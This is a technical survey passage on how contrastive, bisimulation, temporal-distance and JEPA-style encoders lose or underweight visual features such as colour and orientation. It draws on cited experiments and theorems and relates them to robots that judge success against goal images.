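
Lee and colleagues measured the loss of colour information on ordinary photographs. They trained encoders with SimSiam, which trains a network to predict the embedding of one altered copy of an image from that of another, without comparing them with other images. As they strengthened the colour shifts applied to the copies, the embeddings contained less information about each image's colour histogram. Accuracy at recognising flowers and food, where colour matters, also fell.

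They also swapped the red, green and blue channels of test images and used a linear classifier to identify which of the six possible orders each image had. With a SimSiam encoder, the classifier was right 24.7% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. With an encoder they had trained to keep colour information, it was right 60.5% of the time. One of the six orders exchanges red and blue, which is the mistake on the tray. The SimSiam encoder seems to have lost even coarse colour differences, which is more than the mild shifts alone would explain.

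Engineers accept the loss of colour information because colour distortion improves the standard test scores. When Chen, Kornblith and colleagues raised the strength of the distortion from an eighth of the default to the full default, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so unless the colours are distorted, a network can match the crops by colour histogram without learning anything about the objects.

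Training for invariance to orientation causes similar losses. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020), Xiao, Wang and colleagues added random rotations to MoCo, another contrastive method. They used a linear classifier to predict from the embedding how far an image had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Adding rotations to training lowered accuracy on this task from 61.1% to 43.3%, where chance is 25%, and lowered accuracy at naming objects from 81.0% to 79.4%.

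In a variant, Xiao and colleagues rotated both copies by the same angle. Orientation could then help to match them, so the loss no longer encouraged invariance to it, yet the classifier reached only 45.5%. Part of the original drop may therefore have another cause. An encoder trained only on upright photographs can represent a sideways one as unusual, and training on rotated images removes that clue.

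Such an invariance can help or hurt, depending on the task and sometimes on the category. Xiao and colleagues found that ignoring rotation helped with some flowers but hurt with animals, while ignoring colour helped to sort animals into broad groups but hurt with many birds and flowers. In *MAST*, Huang, Goh and colleagues (2023) removed one augmentation at a time from MoCo's training and found that colour shifts had helped several tasks but made it harder to classify bird species, whereas random cropping had strongly helped every task they tried. Ericsson and colleagues (2021) compared such invariances across a wider range of tasks.

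### Do augmentations work by teaching invariance?

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, dispute the usual account, in which a good augmentation changes only what the task doesn't need. Repeated brightness shifts turn any photograph entirely black or white, so an encoder that was invariant to them would have to give all photographs the same embedding. Engineers could also get full invariance to colour by converting every image to grey, but they avoid this because colour is often useful. Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentations work by occasionally hiding an easy feature, so that the network has to learn others too.

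They tested this with a "viewmaker", a second network trained to make the matching task as hard as possible by adding limited changes to the image. On photographs overlaid with digits, it often scribbled over the digits until they were illegible. The encoder nevertheless learned both the digits and the photographs better than it did with the standard augmentations:

| Training images | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, standard | Overlay, viewmaker | Overlay, standard |
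|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shapes | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| With letters | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

They also proved, for a simple linear model, that adding noise to a feature the model has partly learned makes the next training step improve the weaker features more. The theorem requires small weights and does not directly cover deep networks. Their test images were artificial.

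Their objection is compatible with the content and style theorem, because a feature that the augmentation only sometimes destroys is still partly shared between the copies. If a feature is Gaussian and its values in the two copies have correlation $\alpha$, one copy gives $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\alpha^2)$ bits of information about the other. This is 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99, 1.2 bits at 0.9, 0.2 bits at 0.5, and nothing at zero. The viewmaker leaves the digit legible often enough that storing it is useful. Random mirroring leaves no correlation in handedness, so the objection doesn't apply to the cup and the plate.

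### Why the encoder often keeps more than its training output

Engineers usually apply the loss to the output of an extra network, the projection head, and remove it after training. In SimCLR, the encoder produces 2,048 numbers and a small head reduces them to 128. The head can discard colour to satisfy the loss while the encoder beneath it keeps some of it. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) found evidence of this by reconstructing images from the features before and after the head. The features before the head preserved most of the colour, shape, location and orientation, while those after it kept only what was most useful for telling images apart.

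Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, put a limit on the difference. Let $Y$ be a property of the scene, $Z_1$ the encoder's output and $Z_2$ the head's. Then

$$I(Y;Z_1)\le I(Y;Z_2)+H(Z_1)-I(Z_1;Z_2)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The last two terms together are the information that the head discards. The encoder can know more about the block's colour than the head's output does, but only by as much as the head throws away. Their accompanying lower bound is less useful. It never exceeds the information that the training targets carry about $Y$, and the encoder's output must contain at least that much anyway.

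For an agent that compares embeddings, it matters whether they are taken before or after the head. Distances measured after the head have the invariance that the loss trained for. Embeddings taken before the head may still encode colour, but the loss never directly set how much colour should count towards a distance.

### Easy features that crowd out harder ones

A network can fail to learn a feature even if no augmentation alters it, a problem called feature suppression. InfoNCE only requires the network to find one partner among $K$ candidates, which takes about $\log_2 K$ bits. Once easy features supply those bits, learning others does little to lower the loss.

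In a batch of 1,024 images where both copies of each image carry the same random code, a network that ignores its input has a loss of $\ln 1024\approx 6.9$. If the code has 10 bits, on average one other candidate shares it, and a network that reads only the code gets the loss down to about 0.57. With 15 bits the loss is about 0.02. Once the network reads the code, also encoding the block on the tray could reduce only the loss that remains.

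Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added channels of random bits to images and left those channels unchanged by the augmentations. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features of the images, and using other contrastive losses didn't solve the problem. Larger batches help, but each added bit requires roughly doubling the batch size. A variational autoencoder trained on the same data was barely affected, because it still had to reconstruct the pixels.

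They also trained SimCLR on pictures of two handwritten digits. One digit always measured 20 by 20 pixels, while the other grew from one experiment to the next. Afterwards, a linear classifier tried to read a small digit that stood alone on the canvas:

| Width of the other digit in training | Accuracy on the small digit |
|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% |
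| 60 pixels | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% |
| No training at all | about 16.5% |

A network trained with labels for the digits stayed at about 99% throughout, so the small digit could be learned. Lowering the temperature helped, but accuracy still fell to 39.9% at the largest size. Giving up pixel reconstruction therefore doesn't necessarily keep small objects in the learned representation. Suppression may also explain why the floor vanished from Okada and Taniguchi's predictions, with the robot's posture as the easy feature.

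Better optimization won't reliably fix this. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that, with unlimited candidates and evenly distributed features, some encoders reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while ignoring a given feature, and others reach the same loss while keeping it. This is compatible with the result of von Kügelgen and colleagues, whose encoder keeps all of the content, because the two papers make different assumptions about the size of the embedding. Robinson and colleagues consider features that can each fill the whole embedding space, so storing one of them is enough to spread the images out as far as possible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume an embedding that is full only when it holds all of the content.

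In experiments on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, Robinson and colleagues found that encoders with a lower loss captured colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the matching task harder, for example with a lower temperature, made encoders better at capturing shape and texture but worse at capturing colour. They reduced this trade-off by shifting the embeddings during training to hide whatever features the network was currently using. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) instead proposes training in stages, each meant to add new features while preserving the earlier ones.

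### Captions as the second copy

CLIP and similar encoders learn from images paired with text. One network embeds the image, another the caption, and a contrastive loss trains them to match each image with its own caption among the others in the batch. A caption such as "a red block on a tray" fits every position of the block equally well, so position cancels out of the best possible score just as a randomized hue does, even though no one randomizes the position. The same applies to a cup's orientation or the exact number of screws in a box, which captions seldom mention. The content and style theorem doesn't formally cover this case, because it assumes that the same function produced both copies.

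Colour is more likely to be preserved, since people often mention it. But a mention only matters when it helps tell the captions apart. If the other captions in the batch describe a cat, a beach and a wedding, the word "block" is enough to identify the right one. The word "red" starts to matter when another caption describes a blue block.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embedding but below 0.6 in that of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. These "CLIP-blind pairs" included pictures that clearly differed in orientation, count or position. *Learning the Unlearned* connects such unreasonably high similarities with feature suppression. An agent that judged success by CLIP's cosine similarity, with a cut-off of 0.95, would accept either image in a pair as a match for the other.

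A high similarity doesn't prove that CLIP has erased the difference. The pairs also come from encoders available by early 2024, so they show that the failure occurs in widely used models, but not how often it occurs in newer ones.

### Training an encoder to keep what the augmentation changes

Researchers have tried to keep the benefits of augmentation without losing the features it alters. Xiao and colleagues gave the encoder several heads, each with its own embedding space. One space is invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others is sensitive to a single one. To train the colour-sensitive space, they make extra copies of each image. A copy with the same colour shift as the original view counts as a match, while copies with different colour shifts count as mismatches. The shared encoder must then keep colour information, because this head can't separate matches from mismatches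 without it.

Treating rotation this way gave 65.2% accuracy at identifying an image's orientation, compared with 43.3% when Xiao and colleagues simply added rotation to MoCo. A colour-sensitive space raised accuracy on bird species from 36.7% to 40.1%. With spaces for both colour and rotation, accuracy on a large collection of plant and animal species rose from 36.2% to 44.0%, but accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories used in training fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. Joining the outputs of all the heads recovered that loss and raised the species score to 46.1%. The method needs an additional copy of each image for every augmentation treated this way.

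Huang and colleagues use one embedding with a learned mask for each augmentation. Each mask selects the dimensions in which the two copies should agree despite that augmentation, and the masks may overlap. This takes far fewer parameters than separate heads. After training, they discard the masks and pass on the encoder's full output, so the model for each later task has to learn which dimensions to use.

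Lee and colleagues have the network predict what the augmentation did. From the encoder's outputs for two copies, a small extra network estimates how their crops differed in position and size, and how their colour shifts differed in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Training adds the prediction error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}$$

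The extra network can only succeed if the encoder's output still contains the colours and the layout of each copy. These were the results for SimSiam:

| Training | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam alone | 59.2% | 34.0% |
| Also predicting the crop | 62.1% | 35.7% |
| Also predicting the colour shift | 71.1% | 40.3% |
| Also predicting both | 72.2% | 41.6% |

Predicting both also cut the error in locating birds within photographs by 27%. Across two training methods and 11 datasets, it improved 20 of 22 results with almost no extra computation.

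An agent would not automatically benefit from these gains. Lee and colleagues measured how similar an altered copy remained to its original after the projection head, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.925 with the extra prediction and 0.926 without it. The encoder had kept more colour information, but the head's output was about as invariant as before. An agent that measured distance in that output would still accept the blue block.

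Both methods also depend on augmentations that change the colour of the whole picture. A network can estimate such a shift from the overall tint without detecting the colour of a small block. Flower and food photographs usually show a large subject, so Lee and colleagues' results don't establish whether the encoder would detect a colour change in only the block on the tray.

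## Features lost when training keeps only what matters for control

Engineers who train an encoder for a robot can usually record the robot's actions and what followed, and sometimes a reward for each step, as well as images. Several training objectives use these records to keep the features that matter for control and deliberately discard the rest, so that shadows or passing clouds don't distract the agent. This can work well for one known task, but someone who supplies a goal image later may care about a feature that the training signal didn't cover.

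### Features that reveal the agent's action

An inverse model takes the embeddings of two observations and predicts which action led from the first to the second. Training an encoder together with such a model favours features that the agent's actions change, because those features help predict the action. StarWM's attention module learned partly from this kind of training signal.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, worked out when such an encoder keeps enough information for an agent to act well. They define sufficiency relative to a set of reward functions. A representation is sufficient if it gives two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ the same embedding only when

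$$Q_r^*(s_1,a)=Q_r^*(s_2,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every reward $r$ in the set. $Q_r^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. An objective is sufficient only if every representation that maximizes it is. Rakelly and colleagues assumed data from every state and perfect optimization, so better data or training can't rescue an objective that fails their analysis.

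The inverse objective maximizes $I(A_t;Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$, the information that a later embedding adds about the current action. It fails in a small world where the agent must take one action in state $s_0$ and the other in $s_1$ to reach a high reward. A representation that merges $s_0$ and $s_1$ still maximizes the objective, because the next state shows which action the agent took. But an agent using it can't tell which action to choose, and its return is 0.5 instead of the optimal 1.0. Also requiring the embedding to predict the current reward doesn't help if $s_0$ and $s_1$ give the same reward.

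Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a traffic light. Nothing the car does changes the light, so the encoder may not record its colour, and the car may run a red light. A robot arm can move a block but can't recolour it, so the same objective does little to make the encoder record whether the block is red or blue. The encoder might not even record the block, since the command can usually be inferred from the arm's own movement.

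### Leaving out the action, or putting it back

Another common objective ignores actions and maximizes $I(Z_{t+k};Z_t)$, the information that the current embedding carries about a later one. The counterexample has four states and two equally likely actions. From $s_0$ and $s_3$ the agent moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and from there it moves back to $s_0$ or $s_3$. Only $s_2$ gives a reward, and the action that leads there from $s_0$ is the wrong one in $s_3$. For an agent that visits all four states equally often, looking one step ahead, the numbers are:

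| | All four states kept apart | $s_0$ and $s_3$ merged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next embedding | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Uncertainty left, given the current embedding | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| State-only information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left, given the action too | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Forward information | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Return | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Merging the two states lowers the total uncertainty about the next embedding by exactly as much as it lowers the uncertainty that remains once the current embedding is known, so the state-only objective has the same value whether or not they are merged. Forward information, $I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t)$, also includes the action and is strictly higher when the states are kept separate.

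Rakelly and colleagues tested all three objectives on images from a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained agents on the embeddings. A decoder located the fruit poorly from the inverse objective's embeddings, and the agent trained on them learned more slowly and reached a lower final return.

In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current position gives no information about its later one. A decoder given the state-only embedding predicted whether the gripper was open with about chance accuracy. An agent that judged goal images with this embedding could count a block as released while still holding it.

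The embedding trained for forward information worked in both games. The gap between this embedding and those trained with the insufficient objectives widened when Rakelly and colleagues filled the background with randomly coloured circles that were redrawn at every step.

They also proved that forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. If the embedding and the action together carry all the available information about what comes next, they also carry all the available information about future rewards. The guarantee covers having a red block on the tray, because that is a condition on the state. A goal that depends on the past, such as having a plate that someone has already washed, is covered only if the state records the washing.

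The drawback is that the embedding has to keep every predictable feature, including the hands of a clock on the wall. It can drop only features such as noise that changes independently at each step. Rakelly and colleagues conjectured that no smaller representation would be sufficient for every task, but did not prove it. Their guarantee also covers only the choice of actions, so an embedding can satisfy it even if colour barely affects the latent distance.

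### Features that affect a training reward

An engineer who doesn't want to keep everything predictable can use a reward to pick out the part that counts. Bisimulation is the standard way to do this. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained encoders to follow a graded version, the bisimulation metric:

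$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\lvert R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\rvert+c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);d\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $c$ is a constant below 1. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. $W_1$ uses $d$ itself to measure distances between next states, so the definition is recursive.

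If a block's colour affects neither the reward nor the way anything else changes, then $d$ is zero between any two states that differ only in colour. The distance $d$ can be computed by setting all distances to zero and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which converges because $c<1$. In each round, the first term is zero because the two states have equal rewards. Their possible next states can be paired so that each pair differs at most in colour, and such pairs had a distance of zero in the previous round, so the second term is also zero and the distance stays at zero.

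If an engineer rewards the robot for putting any block on the tray, an encoder that exactly follows this metric gives the red and blue blocks the same embedding. If someone later supplies a photograph of a red block as the goal, no threshold on embedding distance can reject the blue block without also rejecting the red one.

Discarding features that don't matter for control helps with the task the engineer had in mind. Zhang and colleagues played natural videos behind simulated robots and found their method substantially more robust than methods based on reconstruction or contrastive learning. In a simulated highway drive, the method learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day.

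The theoretical guarantee is a bound on value. For a given policy, the expected returns from two states differ by no more than their distance in a policy-specific version of the metric:

$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j)=\lvert r_i-r_j\rvert+\gamma\,W_1$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the policy's expected rewards in the two states and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound applies to the training reward alone. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, illustrate the aim with a robot that pours coffee and should treat two mugs with slightly different patterns almost identically. Someone who wants coffee in their own mug would disagree, and their wish falls outside the guarantee.

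Two states that differ in a feature that affects the reward can still have a tiny distance between them if the effect comes late. If both states lead to deterministic futures whose rewards are the same except for a difference of 1 after $n$ steps, the distance $d_\pi$ between them is $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a delay of 50 steps, the distance is about 0.005.

Rare rewards cause a more drastic failure. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that until an agent finds a reward, most trajectories look alike, so the encoder may merge states it should keep apart. They counter this by rewarding the agent for surprising outcomes and training an inverse model on the embedding. The inverse model can preserve the arm's position without any reward, but it does nothing to preserve the colour of a traffic light.

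Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the usual bisimulation metric can't represent some distinctive scenarios because it defines the reward difference imprecisely. They propose a more precise definition and adjust the balance between rewards and next states during training instead of fixing it in advance. These changes can help the metric separate states that matter for the training reward, but they don't add information about a different person's goal.

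### Bisimulation without a reward

Robots that work from goal images often have no training reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adapts bisimulation to this setting by dropping the reward term. It starts with frozen features from a pretrained image encoder, usually DINOv2, and trains a second encoder that reduces the features for each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. A world model predicts these smaller embeddings, and a planner minimizes the squared latent distance to the goal image.

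Taken literally, the metric without rewards makes all states equivalent, because the distance between two states is then $\gamma$ times the distance between their successors. If $M$ is the largest distance between any two states, then $M\le\gamma M$, so $M$ must be zero. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that mapping every state to a single point minimizes their bisimulation loss, and they add a term that requires the embeddings to vary.

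Later in training, they exempt the direction of greatest variance from that requirement because it mostly reflected the background in their maze images. An engineer's judgment that the background is irrelevant therefore partly determines what the encoder discards. That judgment suits a maze, but a person who wants a wall repainted cares about the background.

They compared their model with DINO-WM, which plans on the DINOv2 features directly. One task was to steer a ball through a maze and the other was to push a T-shaped block into place, with only 1,000 training samples. The last column averages the relative fall in success over five visual changes, four to the background and one that added moving dots:

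| Task and model | Success, usual background | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| Maze, DINO-WM trained on varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% |
| Maze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% |
| Pushing, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% |
| Pushing, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% |

This is good evidence of lower distractor sensitivity, but it isn't much evidence about over-invariance, because every change was to something the task ignores. An encoder that had also lost a relevant colour could have scored just as well. On the pushing task with the usual background, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 18 of 50 trials and DINO-WM in 24. The smaller embedding may have lost some detail about the block's position, though a gap of six trials could also be chance.

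Toso and colleagues also prove that states close together in the reward-free metric have similar planning costs. But the planning cost is the latent distance to the goal, and the theorem doesn't involve the person's judgment of success. It can therefore hold even if the embedding ignores a feature that determines whether the task is done.

### Features that take time to change

Temporal distance is another way to do without a reward. Mendonca and colleagues compared it with cosine distance in their 2021 agent, LEXA. This distance gives more weight to features that take longer to change.

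Mendonca and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps separate two embeddings in a sequence imagined by the world model, as a fraction of the longest imagined sequence. They also trained it on pairs from different sequences, labelled with the maximum distance of 1, so that goals too far away to appear in the same sequence would count as distant. The agent's reward was the negative of the predicted distance.

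Any difference that the agent could remove quickly gets a small distance, however much the person cares about it. Suppose that the longest sequence is 50 steps:

| What is still wrong | Steps to fix | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper hasn't released the block | 1 | 0.02 |
| A switch is off instead of on | 5 | 0.10 |
| The block is on the wrong side of the table | 40 | 0.80 |

With a success threshold of 0.15, the agent would stop while still holding the block, or with the switch off. An agent with no threshold that just minimizes the distance would keep going if the estimates were exact, but an error of a few steps could hide either difference. The problem can grow as the agent improves, because the estimates reflect how the current policy behaves. When the policy learns to correct a feature faster, that feature adds less to the distance.

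The blue block on the tray is an easier case. If the red block is elsewhere on the table, swapping them takes many steps, so the temporal distance is large. If there is no red block, the goal is unreachable and the true distance is infinite. A learned distance may not reflect this if the training data never included blocks of different colours, or if the encoder had already discarded colour.

Temporal distance can also be too strict. If someone takes the goal photograph at noon and the robot works at dusk, no action can restore the noon light. Under an exact temporal distance, the task would then count as impossible unless someone specifies that lighting doesn't matter.

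### When a goal representation may discard a feature

*Dual Goal Representations* uses temporal distance to make a formal case for discarding information. It represents a goal $g$ by how far it is from every state:

$$\varphi^\vee(g)=\big(d^*(s_1,g),\,d^*(s_2,g),\,\dots\big)$$

In a deterministic world, $d^*(s,g)$ is the length of the shortest path from $s$ to $g$. The paper's first theorem is that a policy that sees only the current state and the list of distances from every state to the goal can be as good at reaching any goal as an optimal policy that sees the goal itself. The second is that two images of the same underlying state have the same list, so noise in the image does not change the list.

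These theorems cover every goal of the form "reach state $g$", but what they allow an encoder to discard depends on when two states count as the same. If success means matching the state exactly, the list of distances discards nothing, because only $g$ is at distance zero from $g$ and so different goals have different lists. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if an encoder sees only the goal, and its output is enough to recover the optimal value from every state, then it must keep all the information in the goal.

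The second theorem avoids this by assuming that each image shows a latent state plus irrelevant variation, and by defining success as reaching the right latent state. For a robot, the paper suggests that the latent state could be the true poses of the arm and the objects. If a modeller then treats a block's colour as irrelevant variation, goal images that differ only in whether the block is red or blue get the same representation. The theorem still holds, because placing a blue block counts as success even if the person wanted a red one. The guarantee doesn't cover wishes that depend on something the modeller left out of the latent state.

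A network learns to estimate the value of each state for each goal from an embedding of the state and an embedding of the goal. The policy receives the goal's embedding instead of its raw measurements. With one standard learning algorithm, this change raised average success over 13 simulated tasks from 34% to 41%. On a task with two cubes, success rose from 35% to 60%.

In two puzzles with camera images, the goals are patterns of coloured buttons. Policies that saw the raw goal image solved 22% and 65% of the test cases, while policies that used any of the five learned goal representations solved none. The paper found that processing the goal image separately from the current view is a more likely cause than lost colour. When an ordinary policy's network did this instead of stacking the two images at the input, its success rate also fell to 0%.

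### Knowing the distance but not the direction

Hyeon and colleagues studied robots with two levels of control, where a planner passes the embedding of a subgoal to a controller that chooses the movements. Engineers often train this embedding to predict values. Hyeon and colleagues show that an embedding trained this way can be perfect for estimating how far away a goal is and still be useless for reaching it. On a number line, goals one step to the left and one step to the right have the same value but require opposite moves.

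Let $S$ be the state, $G$ the goal and $Z$ its representation, which may also depend on the state. Let $V$ be the optimal value and $A$ the optimal action. Hyeon and colleagues measure what $Z$ has lost in two ways:

$$\Delta_V=I(V;G\mid S,Z)\qquad\qquad \Delta_A=I(A;G\mid S,Z)$$

$Z$ is value-sufficient if $\Delta_V=0$, meaning that seeing the actual goal would reveal nothing more about the value. It is action-sufficient if $\Delta_A=0$. The controller's average divergence from the optimal policy provably equals its modelling error plus $\Delta_A$. More training can reduce the modelling error, but $\Delta_A$ remains as long as the representation stays the same.

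For a value-sufficient representation, they also prove that

$$\Delta_A=I(A;G\mid S,V)-I(A;Z\mid S,V)$$

The first term is how much the best action still depends on the goal once the value is known. The second is how much of that dependence $Z$ captures. This is consistent with the theorem about dual representations, because a dual representation records the goal's distance from every state, including the neighbouring ones, so a policy can work out which move brings the goal closer. A policy can't work this out from the current state's distance alone.

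To measure these losses exactly, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4-by-4 grid with a red cube and a blue cube. A goal names one cube and the square where the agent should release it, which gives 32 goals. Four of the representations they tested were:

| What the representation records | $\Delta_V$ | $\Delta_A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Which cube, and the full displacements | 0 | 0 |
| Which cube, and only the directions | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
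| Only the distances | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only the optimal value | 0 | 0.23 |

The first three representations also record what the gripper is holding. The last two omit which cube the goal specifies, yet both predict values perfectly. Hyeon and colleagues also generated 2,000 random representations, and across these the agent's success followed $\Delta_A$ much more closely than $\Delta_V$.

Their remedy is to train the goal encoder together with the controller, using the controller's loss for predicting actions. If that loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, then $\Delta_A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this worked much better than an encoder trained to predict values:

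| Task | Value-based encoder | Action-based encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Cubes, from camera images | 5% | 53% |

On the three-cube task, success was 23% when both levels received the raw goal instead of an embedding. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail in the raw goal, which makes it harder for the planner to predict a good subgoal. Discarding information can therefore help a great deal if the encoder keeps what the controller needs.

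The guarantee covers only the goals that occur in training, and only on average. In the grid, goals name the red cube as often as the blue one, so an action-sufficient encoder has to keep the colour wherever it changes the best action. If every goal had named the red cube, the encoder could have dropped it. The guarantee also gives rare goals little protection. If a feature decides between two actions in one case in a thousand, losing it adds at most 0.001 bits to $\Delta_A$, and even a small $\varepsilon$ might allow that increase.

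None of the 32 goals specifies where both cubes should be. Someone who photographs the red cube in one corner and the blue cube in another may want both positions matched, but an encoder can be perfectly action-sufficient for the 32 goals without recording where the second cube belongs.

When measuring information, Hyeon and colleagues also excluded every state in which the named cube was already on its target square. The values of $\Delta_A$ therefore describe how well a representation guides the agent towards a goal. They don't describe how well the agent can tell whether it has reached the goal, which is the judgement it gets wrong in a false success.

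## Features that are stored but barely affect the distance

An encoder can also keep a feature but give it almost no influence on latent distance, as with the block's colour in the toy embedding when $w=0.04$. Much of the evidence for this comes from a recent family of world models that learn by predicting embeddings.

### A world model that predicts embeddings

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns without reconstructing pixels. Its encoder turns each video frame into an embedding. A predictor takes that embedding and the robot's action and predicts the embedding of the next frame. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small model of this kind that trains in a few hours on a single GPU and describes each image with 192 numbers. Its prediction loss is

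$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the embedding of the actual next frame and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the prediction. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together, so giving every image the same embedding would reduce the loss to zero. Researchers call this collapse.

LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second loss term called SIGReg. At each training step, SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) along each one. A collapsed encoder's embeddings would have no variance in any direction, so the penalty would be large.

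The training data are recorded frames and actions, with no rewards or success labels. A planner then scores each candidate action sequence by the squared distance in latent space between its predicted outcome and the goal image.

DINO-WM avoids collapse by training only a predictor, on frozen features from DINOv2, which was trained on over a hundred million images. These features represent an image as a grid of patches, which makes planning slow. When Hu and colleagues ran both models at their largest search budget, a single plan took about 91 seconds with DINO-WM and 1.2 seconds with LeWorldModel.

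### Why spreading the embeddings out is not enough

SIGReg's penalty depends on the overall distribution of embeddings. It would stay the same if the images in a batch swapped embeddings, so it cannot favour the features that a task depends on. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection about actions in *AVL-JEPA*. An encoder that has lost all information about what actions do can still satisfy such a penalty if the images vary enough.

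The prediction loss also doesn't determine how much each feature affects the distance. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that two world models can make equally exact predictions but rank the same two goals in opposite orders. If the current state is at the origin of a two-dimensional embedding, with one goal at $(1,0)$ and another at $(0,2)$, the goal at $(1,0)$ is nearer. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 in both the encoder and the predictor keeps every prediction exact but moves that goal to $(3,0)$, making it the farther of the two. The proof works for any two goals that lie in different directions from the current state.

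SIGReg would counteract this stretching because it pushes the variance in every direction toward 1. But a direction that records a block's position would then contribute no more to the distance than one that records a shadow.

Experiments also suggest that low prediction error doesn't reliably indicate a usable distance. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that planning worked substantially better on DINO features than on those of a masked autoencoder, even though the prediction loss was about a hundred times larger with DINO. The two losses are in different units, so the ratio means little. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, compared LeWorldModel checkpoints on Two-Room, a simple task in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. A checkpoint with a one-step prediction error of 0.116 reached 26% of distant goals, while one with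 an error of 0.829 reached 80%. Each was a single training run, and the runs differed in several settings, so the cause of the worse distance can't be determined from this comparison.

### Metric leverage

Hu and colleagues, whose paper proposes a repair called SCALE, measure how much each direction of an embedding counts. Centre the embeddings and rotate the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. These axes are the principal directions. Let $c$ be one image's coordinate along such a direction, with variance $\lambda$, and let $c'$ be the coordinate of another image drawn independently. Then

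$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-c')^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[c^2]+\mathbb{E}[c'^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[c']=2\lambda$$

because both means are zero. The axes are perpendicular, so squared distance is the sum of these terms over all directions. Hu and colleagues call $2\lambda$ the direction's metric leverage. A direction's share of the expected squared distance is its variance divided by the total variance.

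A probe is indifferent to leverage, as in the toy embedding, and Hu and colleagues turn this into a proof. Let the embedding have $d_z$ coordinates, of which $d_q$ hold the task's state $q$ (the position of a block, say) multiplied by a small number $\alpha$. The other coordinates hold unrelated variation with variance 1. Dividing by $\alpha$ recovers the state exactly. The squared distance between two images is

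$$\lVert z-z'\rVert^2=A+\alpha^2B$$

where $A$ comes from the unrelated coordinates and $B=\lVert q-q'\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the states. With Gaussian coordinates, $A$ and $B$ are independent, with variances $8(d_z-d_q)$ and $8d_q$. The correlation between latent distance and state distance, both squared, is therefore

$$\rho=\left(1+\frac{d_z-d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\right)^{-1/2}$$

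which falls to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks. With 192 coordinates, six of them for the state, the formula gives:

| Scale of the state coordinates ($\alpha$) | Share of expected squared distance | Correlation with state distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.18 |
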